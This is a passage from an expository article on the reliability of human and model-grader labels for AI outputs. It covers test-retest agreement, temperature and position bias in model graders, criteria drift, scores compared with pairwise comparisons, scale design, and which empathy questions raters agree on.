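The bottom-left cell should be nearly empty. By the formula above, raters can't agree with one another more than they agree with their own earlier answers, unless something changes between the two rounds or the sample is small.

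More labels help with random slips because a majority vote cancels many of them out. When raters have different standards, extra labels only measure the split more precisely. Asking a hundred more people like Ana, Ben and Carla would show the shop that about two-thirds find the reply warm, but the shop would still have to define warmth or report that fraction.

The table can guide an investigation, but it can't diagnose individual items. Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these classes did not predict either kind of agreement. The two researchers' agreement on the classes was itself low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

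### Stable people who disagree

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of different standards. Eight people compared 90 pairs of model responses. Each pair contained two responses to the same question, and three people rated it. They rated overall similarity from 1 to 5, and a day later they rated similarity of meaning and of form separately.

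In each round, every labeller saw three of the pairs twice. The repeat showed the two responses in reverse order and came at least 12 items after the original. This gave 24 repeated ratings for each question, and none differed from the original rating by more than one point.

| Similarity | Repeats with the same rating | Two people within one point | Alpha between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
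| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |

Most of the disagreement about meaning must come from lasting differences in what people count as the same meaning, because raters changed their own answers too little to explain it. Five of the 24 repeated ratings changed by one point, so the average squared change was 0.21. Two different people were at least two points apart in 18.5% of comparisons, so their average squared difference was at least 0.74, about three and a half times as large.

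In one pair, both responses explain that a linear graph is a chain of connected points, but their definitions conflict and their examples differ. Three labellers rated the similarity of meaning 4, 3 and 2, and all three rated the form 1. A labeller looking for a shared main idea would rate meaning high, while one comparing details would rate it low. The instructions mentioned main points, recommendations and information together, so either reading was reasonable.

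The labellers gave their repeat answers in the same sitting, however, so memory may have made them look more consistent than they would have been two weeks later. The gap between the two alphas also doesn't prove that people disagree much more about meaning than about form. Two labellers were within a point of each other almost equally often on both questions, and Qiu and colleagues had edited some responses to make their form more varied, which tends to raise alpha.

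Self-consistency over longer periods also depends on the question. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had devised the functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the lower agreement on them. But they were bare names without definitions, which left plenty of room to interpret them differently each time. The study had only one rater, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

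### Repeating a model grader

A model grader has no memory of its earlier verdicts if each request starts a new session, so researchers don't need to disguise repeated items. Its answers can still vary because a language model calculates probabilities for the next word and then picks a word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.6. The graders had three tasks:

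- In SummaC, they judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its article.
- In SummEval, they scored summaries from 1 to 5 on the benchmark's four dimensions.
- In MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie.

| Grader | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
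| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most self-consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. On SummEval, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly self-consistent when scoring coherence and consistency, but not fluency. Alpha can be low when most scores are alike, which may partly explain the fluency result. Adding worked examples to the SummaC prompt, or asking the model to reason step by step, made almost no difference to self-consistency.

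### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Repeated runs of a model often differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 graders at temperature zero, three to five times per item, and disabled caching so that no service could return a stored answer. Average test-retest reliability was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set whose items have objectively correct answers. One likely cause of the differences between runs is that servers process requests in varying groups, which changes the rounding slightly and can change the choice between two almost equally probable words.

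A model grader can also give the same answer every time despite being uncertain. At temperature zero, a grader that gives "yes" a probability of 51% will answer yes every time, just like one that gives it 99%. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature would show the difference.

A fixed setting also doesn't remove the grader's other biases, such as favouring whichever reply comes first. Researchers detect this bias by swapping the order of the two replies and counting how often the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first reply's share of wins was from 50%. For Qwen 3 8B, the difference was 19 points, although the model's test-retest reliability was 0.99. High reliability doesn't rule out this bias, because a grader that always chose the first reply would be perfectly repeatable.

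Swapping the order of the two answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder set. GPT-4o-mini changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer on JudgeBench. A swap test on easy items can therefore miss a problem that appears on difficult ones. Norman and colleagues recommend testing both orders and doing at least three runs at temperature zero.

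The effect of the prompt's wording needs a separate test. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in producing an answer. The shop could write five versions of its tone instruction that mean the same thing and compare the verdicts. This test works even for a grader that always gives the same answer to a fixed prompt.

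Zhu also warns against confusing self-consistency with the "internal consistency" measured by KR-20, a statistic from educational testing. KR-20 measures how closely a checklist's yes-or-no items vary together. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 constructed science answers on ten items each and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

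### Repeatable graders that people disagree with

Tiwari compared the scores of two small graders, running on local hardware, with the average scores of nine people. The graders scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average difference from people's scores | +23.0 | +9.5 |

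Llama repeated its own scores more consistently than the other grader but was less accurate. In mathematics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human scores.

Tiwari's human scores are suspiciously consistent. The correlation between pairs of labellers averaged 0.967 and was never below 0.939. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, each labeller's random error would be only about 4.5 points. In contrast, a single SummEval expert's coherence ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.559. Tiwari also reports an ICC of 0.996, but that is the reliability of the nine labellers' average score, and it follows from the high correlations between labellers.

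The responses may have been unusually easy to tell apart. They came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. If most of its answers were plainly bad and a few were right, any careful reader would rank them similarly. The labellers may also have shared scores or a detailed marking scheme. Tiwari says they worked independently, but doesn't say who they were or what written guidance they had, so the cause remains unclear.

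The main finding probably holds either way. At worst, nine copied scores would represent one person's opinion. If that person were as noisy as a SummEval expert, a perfect grader would still reach a correlation of about 0.75, more than twice what either grader achieved.

### When criteria shift

Raters may change an answer by mistake, or because seeing more examples has taught them what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed people grading model outputs while they wrote criteria for automatic checks. Grading led participants to change their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted an existing one, for example by requiring most of the entities in a response to be proper nouns, rather than all of them.

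One participant gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A repeat test would count this grade as consistent, although it no longer matched the participant's opinion.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar shifts among experts and lay users. After seeing outputs, both groups proposed more criteria about formatting and readability, while some of their earlier themes became less common. The researchers are more concerned about the shift among experts, whose original criteria came from knowledge of the subject.

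Unlike random slips, drift often moves ratings in one direction, so it helps to check whether the average rating of repeated items has changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated new AI-generated research ideas in each of two waves, along with one human-written idea that stayed the same. The researchers used the change in that idea's ratings to correct the comparison between waves. Suppose the shop's average warmth score rises by 0.5 points after a model update. If old replies, mixed in with the new ones, also score 0.3 points higher than before, only 0.2 points of the rise reflect warmer replies.

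If the criteria are still changing, the shop should label a first batch, settle the definitions, and then label that batch again. Otherwise it may tune its grader on labels that follow an early standard and test it on labels that follow a later one, and the grader will score lower for following the labels it was tuned on.

A grader's standard can also shift when the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such changes by substituting a smaller model, or by instructing the grader to choose the lower score when two scores both seem to fit. Regrading a fixed set of old replies after every update would reveal either change.

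### What averaging several runs can repair

Averaging several runs reduces random noise, just as averaging several raters does, but it leaves any error that all the runs share. In Tiwari's study, the average of three Llama runs was still 23 points too high.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a majority vote helps only on items where the grader is right more than half the time. If it is right 80% of the time on an item, the majority of three runs is right 90% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

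*Rating Roulette* shows how these effects combine in practice. The figures below are balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on SummaC.

| Grader | One run, on average | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If Qwen3's errors had been independent from run to run, a majority vote would have raised its accuracy to about 89%. With voting, accuracy was 80.6%, so most of the errors must have recurred. Switching off sampling, by setting the temperature to zero, lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with a single run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but a team that does so mainly loses the modest gain from voting.

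Averaging over both orders of a pair cancels a grader's preference for the first reply, and averaging over several prompt wordings reduces the influence of any one. Repeating an identical prompt does neither, and it can take many repeats to tell similar models apart. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o Mini graded each sampled item ten times, and the confidence intervals for the average scores were still about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

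Running a grader more times is of little use when it and the human labellers apply different criteria. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a grader marked and categorized passages in AI-generated stories. For stories in Hausa, the passages it marked in different runs matched with an F1 of 0.82, but its average F1 against human labels over three runs was 0.08 for exact matches and 0.20 when partial matches counted.

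## Scores, comparisons and rating scales: which answer formats people use consistently

Survey researchers often divide answering a question into four steps, an account associated with the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. People work out what the question means, gather the evidence, form a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the available answers. Ana, Ben and Carla disagreed about the kettle reply at the first step, because "warm" meant something different to each of them. Raters can also disagree at the last step. If Ana and Ben both find a reply fairly warm, Ana may call that a 3 out of 5 and Ben a 4.

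The wording of a question mainly affects the first three steps, and the answer format mainly affects the last. People can give a score, choose between two outputs, or answer yes or no, and they use some of these formats more consistently than others.

### Scoring and ranking translations

An early large test of answer formats came from a 2007 workshop on machine translation, which Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe. More than 100 people spent 330 hours judging translations between English and four other languages. They did three tasks:

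- They scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency (how good the language was) and from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept).
- They ranked several translations of the same sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed.
- They ranked translations of a short phrase, highlighted within the sentence.

Several people judged some of the same items, and each person judged a tenth of their items twice. For the rankings, two people counted as agreeing about a pair of translations if they put the two in the same order or both called them a tie. The researchers later turned the fluency and adequacy scores into rankings too.

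| Task | Two people give the same answer | Agreement between people, corrected for chance | Self-agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 40.0% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy score | 38.0% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Fluency scores turned into ranks | 52.0% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy scores turned into ranks | 53.8% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Ranking sentences | 58.2% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Ranking phrases | 69.3% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

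The paper calculates kappa with chance agreement fixed at 1/5 for scores and 1/3 for rankings, whereas Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often people gave each answer. For example, if people had given the five fluency scores 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time, chance agreement under Cohen's method would be 26%, and kappa would fall from 0.25 to 0.19. The figures in the table therefore can't be compared directly with Cohen's kappas from other studies.

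Ranking a pair has three possible outcomes and a score has five, so part of the gain might come from having fewer ways to disagree. Converting the scores to ranks tests this because it leaves the same three outcomes. It also removes the effect of constant differences in strictness, which don't change the order. The conversion raised agreement only to 0.28 and 0.31, still below the 0.37 for direct ranking, so neither fewer outcomes nor constant differences in strictness can explain the whole gain.

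People repeated their own direct rankings 74.9% of the time, against about 69% for rankings converted from scores. Agreement between people rose by about as much as this gain of 5 to 6 points, which suggests that individual judgements became less erratic and that people's standards did not move closer together. One likely reason is that a five-point scale forces ties. A judge who finds one translation slightly better may give both a 3 one day, and a 3 and a 4 on another. However, the ranking task also asked a different question, which was which translation was best overall, and did not mention fluency or adequacy.

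Agreement was highest for phrases, but the answer format was the same as for whole sentences, so the gain must come from the items being judged. This is probably because a phrase has fewer strengths and weaknesses to weigh against one another.

Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that rankings should replace scores because they were faster and more consistent. Scoring a sentence took 26 seconds, ranking one took 20, and ranking a phrase took 11. But the 26 seconds covered two scores, or 13 seconds each, so ranking sentences saved time only for someone who would otherwise have collected both scores.

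### Does a comparison help because it needs no standard?

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, give a common explanation for why comparisons are easier than scores. A person can compare two items by looking only at those two, but has to keep a consistent standard across items to score them. For example, someone scoring the shop's replies has to remember in the afternoon what counted as a 4 in the morning.

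Liang and colleagues studied 3,608 conversations between Amazon customers and a chatbot. The customers rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% of the ratings were 5. An expert who read 50 of these top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a lower score. Two experts who compared pairs of conversations instead agreed with a kappa of 0.83. These results fit the explanation but are a weak test of it, because the scores came from untrained customers and the comparisons from trained researchers.

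Having the same people use both formats is a better test. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2021), 100 people judged how human-like an animated character's gestures were. Each person rated ten pairs of videos from 1 to 5 and also chose the more human-like video in each pair. Half did the ratings first, and half did the choices first. The average of 12 people's ratings had a reliability of 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the average of 12 people's choices. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 25 people's ratings to match the reliability of 12 people's choices. A single person's answers were noisy in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.14 for ratings and 0.23 for choices.

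These figures still compare agreement about scores with agreement about choices. The two formats can be compared directly if the scores are converted into choices, as in the 2007 study, and this can also be done for three later studies.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions, such as composition and colour. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and later compared 612 pairs of the same paintings.

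In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions described images. The participants rated ten captions, then compared ten pairs of captions for different images and ten pairs for the same image.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged translations in pointwise and pairwise formats. In the pointwise format, they marked each error in a translation and how serious it was, and a formula turned the marks into a score. In the pairwise format, they chose the better of two translations without marking errors.

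| Study | Measure | Scores turned into choices | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callison-Burch and colleagues | Agreement with chance set at 1/3 | 0.28 and 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Minni and colleagues | Raw agreement, ties left out | about 85% | 90% (same image), 95% (different images) |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.24 |
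| Song and colleagues, English to German | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Direct choices were slightly more consistent in every row. The caption study provides the weakest evidence because it had few items and used different captions for the ratings and the comparisons. The pairs for different images were also easy, because their captions differed by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale in earlier ratings, compared with 1.2 points for captions of the same image.

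The painting study shows how differently people can use a scale. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 10% of the time, while another gave them 81% of the time. Each group of five experts judged a different set of paintings, which may explain some of this variation but is unlikely to explain such a large range.

The experts could look at reference paintings for each score, so they didn't have to rely on memory, yet their comparisons agreed more than their ratings did. Judges in the 2007 study also saw up to five translations on one screen, even when scoring them. Having to remember a standard therefore can't be the only problem with scores. Forced ties probably contribute too. Liang and colleagues mention that Amazon's team observed that users who gave several conversations the same score could still rank them clearly.

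The translators' results fit both explanations. Marking errors doesn't require anyone to remember what a 4 looks like, and it gives finer scores than a five-point scale does. With both difficulties reduced, choosing directly between translations had almost no advantage over marking errors.

Agreement improved more when translators marked errors in two translations side by side, with alpha rising to 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German. For Chinese to English, translators marked an error that appeared in both translations both times in 68% of cases when they saw the two together, compared with 27% when they worked on one at a time. The shop could likewise show labellers two replies at once while still asking about each one separately.

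People can also disagree often when making comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for reports about law and regulation, but 0.35 for the arts. Experts comparing reports don't have to choose a number, but they each still have to decide what makes a report good.

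### What comparisons cost

Comparisons give no absolute level, so the shop could rank all 100 replies by warmth and still not know which are too cold to send.

Statistical models can turn comparisons into scores, but they can't supply this missing level. In the Bradley-Terry model, a common choice, each item has a strength, and the probability that item A beats item B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

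where a and b are the two strengths. Only the difference between them matters, so adding 10 to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. The comparisons therefore fit a set of excellent replies and a set of terrible ones equally well.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by combining the two formats. They used the comparisons to order the paintings and fixed the 1-to-5 scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without these anchors, two methods of calculating scores from the same comparisons ranked the paintings almost identically, but their scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. The anchors reduced this difference to 0.16.

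Allowing ties brings back part of the problem with rating scales, because raters have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. The painting experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. Forbidding ties would hide this disagreement by making raters guess.

A rater may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no ranking can reproduce. If a rater chose at random and never declared a tie, a quarter of all sets of three items would form such a cycle. For the painting experts, between 0.1% and 4.5% of sets were inconsistent, so cycles were a minor problem.

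The biggest drawback of comparisons is the number of pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n items, so 50 paintings make 1,225 pairs and 100 replies make 4,950. The painting experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons, even though they compared only half of the possible pairs.

Ratings may be the better choice for the same amount of work. Two painting experts' rankings correlated at 0.74 on average when they made comparisons and at 0.62 when they gave ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two experts' ratings would raise the reliability from 0.62 to about 0.77. Two experts who each spent half an hour rating would therefore produce a ranking about as reliable as one expert who spent seven hours comparing.

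The experts could probably have made far fewer comparisons and still produced a ranking almost as good. Zhao and colleagues had a model judge all 1,225 pairs, then recalculated the ranking from smaller samples. The ranking stopped improving well before the samples included half of the pairs. When there are only two systems, comparing them is faster than rating each one. In the gesture study, people took 25 seconds to choose between two videos and 31 seconds to rate both, though they could play the videos at the same time only when choosing.

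### Model graders are easier to distract in comparisons

Comparing two outputs draws attention to any difference between them, even one that doesn't matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this affects model graders. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, scored responses from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs of responses, with ties allowed.

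In one experiment, researchers recorded which answer each grader preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, to be wordier, or to flatter the user. The rewriting changed the graders' preferences in about 35% of cases when the graders compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. The results were similar for all four graders and all three kinds of rewriting.

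This difference alone doesn't show that scores are more accurate. A grader that gave every answer a 6 would never change its preference, but it would be useless. The rewriting may also have improved some answers, in which case changing the preference was correct.

A second experiment avoided the doubt about quality by asking graders to judge only whether responses followed formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. A program checked that the responses did. The researchers then changed the style of a response without breaking the instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie. When graders scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When graders compared the responses directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option.

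The two responses in the second experiment were equal on the criterion, so the graders were clearly wrong to prefer one. They probably based their choice on the most noticeable remaining difference, which was style. All four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best graders, so the size of the effect may have changed. The study tested no people, so it can't show whether human labellers are distracted in the same way.

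For the shop, the risk depends on how often two replies are equally good on the criterion. If most replies state the refund deadline, a grader asked which one states it better may choose based on something else. Asking separately whether each reply states the deadline avoids this. If the shop uses comparisons, it can test the grader on pairs that differ only in style and count how often it calls a tie.

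### How many points a scale needs

A scale with few points discards distinctions that people can make, and reducing a score to yes or no discards the most. If two measures are both bell-shaped, splitting one at its median lowers the correlation between them by about a fifth. A scale with very many points requires distinctions that people can't make reliably, so two labellers who agree that a reply is good may score it 71 and 78.

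Wolfert and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people filled in personality questionnaires with between two and eleven answer options. Four or fewer options often made the results less precise, and more than six generally brought no improvement. The participants were describing themselves, so the result may not apply exactly to judging text, but it supports the common choice of five to seven points.

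In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers averaged the people's scores and the models' scores separately for each item, then calculated the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the two sets of averages.

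| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversations) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

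Li and colleagues conclude that a 0–5 scale gives the best agreement between models and people overall, but that the best scale depends on the benchmark. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for STS-B and on 0–10 for MT-Bench. Some models were also exceptions, including Mistral 7B, the weakest of the six, which agreed best with people on 0–100.

The study varied the range of numbers on the scale, but it doesn't show how many points a scale should have, because raters could use fractions on every scale. For example, a rater who would have given 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 on the shortest scale.

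The evidence for 0–5 is also weaker than it looks from the top row. Its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013. The poor result for 0–10 may come from a few people. The six men agreed less with one another on that scale (0.84, compared with 0.90 on the other two), while the six women agreed about equally well on all three. The researchers also repeated the 0–100 test with Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures, which control how random the model's output is. Its agreement with people ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, a wider spread than the 0.05 between the best and worst scales in the top row.

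A score on one scale doesn't always convert to another. After rescaling, each model's scores on the three scales had average correlations of about 0.95 for toxic language and sentence similarity, but only about 0.74 for MT-Bench conversations. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models ran at a temperature of 1. Even so, a team that switches from a five-point scale to a 100-point one can't assume that a 4 will become an 80, and should test its grader again on human labels.

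### Partial credit or yes and no

Many rubrics allow partial credit. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of questions about the works of five Chinese writers. A grader scored answers from 0 (incorrect) to 3 (complete and precise). It also gave yes-or-no verdicts on the evidence systems had retrieved, such as whether a passage supported the answer.

One person checked samples of the grader's work. On 200 answers, the person's scores and the grader's had a weighted kappa of 0.71, and most disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2. On yes-or-no verdicts, the two agreed 91.2% of the time on whether the necessary evidence was present and 88.4% of the time on whether a passage was relevant.

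The yes-or-no verdicts look more consistent, but they were tested differently. The person scored the answers independently, but checked the evidence verdicts by marking whether they agreed with the grader, whose verdicts may have influenced them. Most of the relevance labels were also probably "no", since the grader judged only 2% to 20% of retrieved passages relevant, depending on the system. If the sample was similar, a grader that always answered no would have been right at least 80% of the time.

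Turning the 0-to-3 scores into yes or no gives a closer comparison. Wu and colleagues counted 2 and 3 as correct and 0 and 1 as incorrect, and found that the person and the grader agreed on 82% of answers. They describe this distinction as more robust than the full scale. But the cut falls between 1 and 2, where most of the disagreements were, so a one-point difference there becomes a disagreement about whether the answer is correct.

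A yes-or-no question works best when few items lie near the dividing line. Almost every reply from the shop either states the refund deadline or doesn't, so a middle option would add little. But many replies are somewhat warm, so asking whether a reply is warm, yes or no, turns small differences of opinion into complete disagreements. The shop can check for this by having a few people score a sample from 1 to 5. If most scores are near the ends of the scale, a yes-or-no question will lose little information. If they cluster in the middle, the shop should keep the scale or move the dividing line to a point where fewer replies fall.

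### What labelled points do

A written label gives a number on a rating scale a meaning, so two people who choose 4 have at least seen the same description. Wolfert and colleagues recommend labelling every point on the scale and showing raters examples of poor and excellent items before they start.

Labelling the points on a scale doesn't guarantee agreement, and the labels can be as open to interpretation as the numbers they explain. The 2007 adequacy scale labelled its five points "none", "little", "much", "most" and "all", but people gave the same score only 38% of the time, perhaps because the instructions didn't explain how much meaning counted as "much" and how much as "most". The gesture ratings ran from "not at all" through "slightly", "somewhat" and "moderately" to "extremely", and a single rater's scores had a weighted kappa of only 0.14.

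Longer descriptions can be ambiguous. In the *AuthTrace* rubric, an answer earns a 2 if it covers "most" of the required claims and a 1 if it covers "about half or fewer". An answer that covers three of five claims could fit either description, which may explain some of the disagreement between 1 and 2. Stating the number of claims needed for each score would settle such cases.

The painting experts had a written description of each level as well as the reference paintings, and they still used the scale very differently. How much the descriptions helped is unknown, because no group worked from bare numbers. The translation and gesture studies have the same gap, since none of them compared labelled points with unlabelled ones. A team can test whether its labels help by giving half of its labellers the bare numbers and comparing the agreement within each half.

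## Which questions people answer alike: visible features, inferred feelings and norms

People may answer one question much more consistently than another, even when the raters, texts and scale are the same. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts score 50 replies to people in distress from 0 to 2. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.76 for the question "Does the response make an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?" and 0.29 for whether the response communicated an understanding of those experiences and feelings.

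The answer format was the same both times, so the difference must come from what the experts had to look for, or from how varied their scores were.

### Twenty-one questions about empathy

The full study covered 200 conversations in which one side shared a problem and the other offered support. They came from four datasets, 50 from each, and every dataset had its own questions and scale:

- EPITOME contains replies to posts in Reddit's mental-health forums.
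- Perceived Empathy contains written responses to personal stories.
- Lend an Ear contains four-minute chats about a problem at work.
- Empathetic Dialogues contains short exchanges about emotional situations.

The experts, who also co-wrote the paper, each gave 1,050 ratings. Crowdworkers and three language models answered the same questions. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas for nine of the 21 questions, whose wording is shortened here. The last two columns compare the experts' median score with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and with the average crowd rating.

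| Dataset | Does or would the response ... | Between experts (median) | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | explore the seeker's experiences? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| EPITOME | communicate an understanding of them? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Perceived Empathy | give practical support, such as advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Perceived Empathy | make the discloser feel validated? | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
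| Perceived Empathy | show effort in the writing? | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Lend an Ear | ask questions and encourage elaboration? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Lend an Ear | use paraphrasing to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Lend an Ear | validate the partner's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Lend an Ear | dismiss the partner's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Over all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The 0.60 doesn't show that Gemini judges empathy as well as an expert does, because Gemini had two advantages. Its scores were compared with the median of three experts' scores, which is less noisy than a single expert's. Its prompt also contained a long guide to empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored, while the experts worked from a brief overview.

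Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the same questions where the experts agreed with one another. Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between the Gemini-expert kappas and the expert-expert kappas. With only 21 questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.85.

Some of this correlation is automatic, because disagreement among the experts limits how closely any grader can match their labels. A grader that judged all 21 properties equally well would still appear to do worse on the questions that divided the experts. Agreement among the three models also varied less than agreement among the experts, with alphas from 0.51 to 0.75, compared with 0.29 to 0.78 for the experts. So the correlation helps predict where a grader will match human labels, but it is weak evidence that models and people find the same questions hard.

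There were exceptions. Gemini matched the experts fairly well on whether a response conveyed understanding, even though the experts often disagreed with each other about this. The experts agreed moderately with each other on whether a response dismissed emotions, but Gemini matched them badly.

### Does visibility explain the difference?

Kumar and colleagues think that experts agree when the text contains a visible marker. Advice is easy to recognise, and so is a question that invites someone to say more. Understanding has no such marker, so a rater has to guess what the supporter understood and how the other person would take it.

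The experts and a crowdworker all thought that one Reddit reply conveyed some understanding, but they disagreed about how much. The experts called the understanding weak, citing "Being alone is difficult", which restates the other person's situation. The crowdworker called it strong, citing "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the writer.

Research on evaluative language has found a similar pattern. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Fuoli and colleagues of metaphors in film reviews, in which annotators agreed least about evaluations that the writer had only implied. In the paper's own study, 24 students labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing a feeling, a judgement of someone's behaviour or an appreciation of a thing, and agreed poorly. The difficulty of inferring attitudes may not be the only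 reason, because the students were not native English speakers.

Several of the empathy questions don't fit the explanation. A text doesn't show whether its reader will feel validated or how hard its writer worked, yet the experts agreed on both about as well as on encouraging elaboration. Paraphrasing is visible in the text, but the experts' median kappa for it was only 0.43.

The experts may have judged effort by something visible, such as the length of the response. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain how people can agree about something they can't observe.

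The result for feeling validated probably has another cause. The nine questions about these responses also asked whether the discloser would feel understood, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the questions overlapped with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

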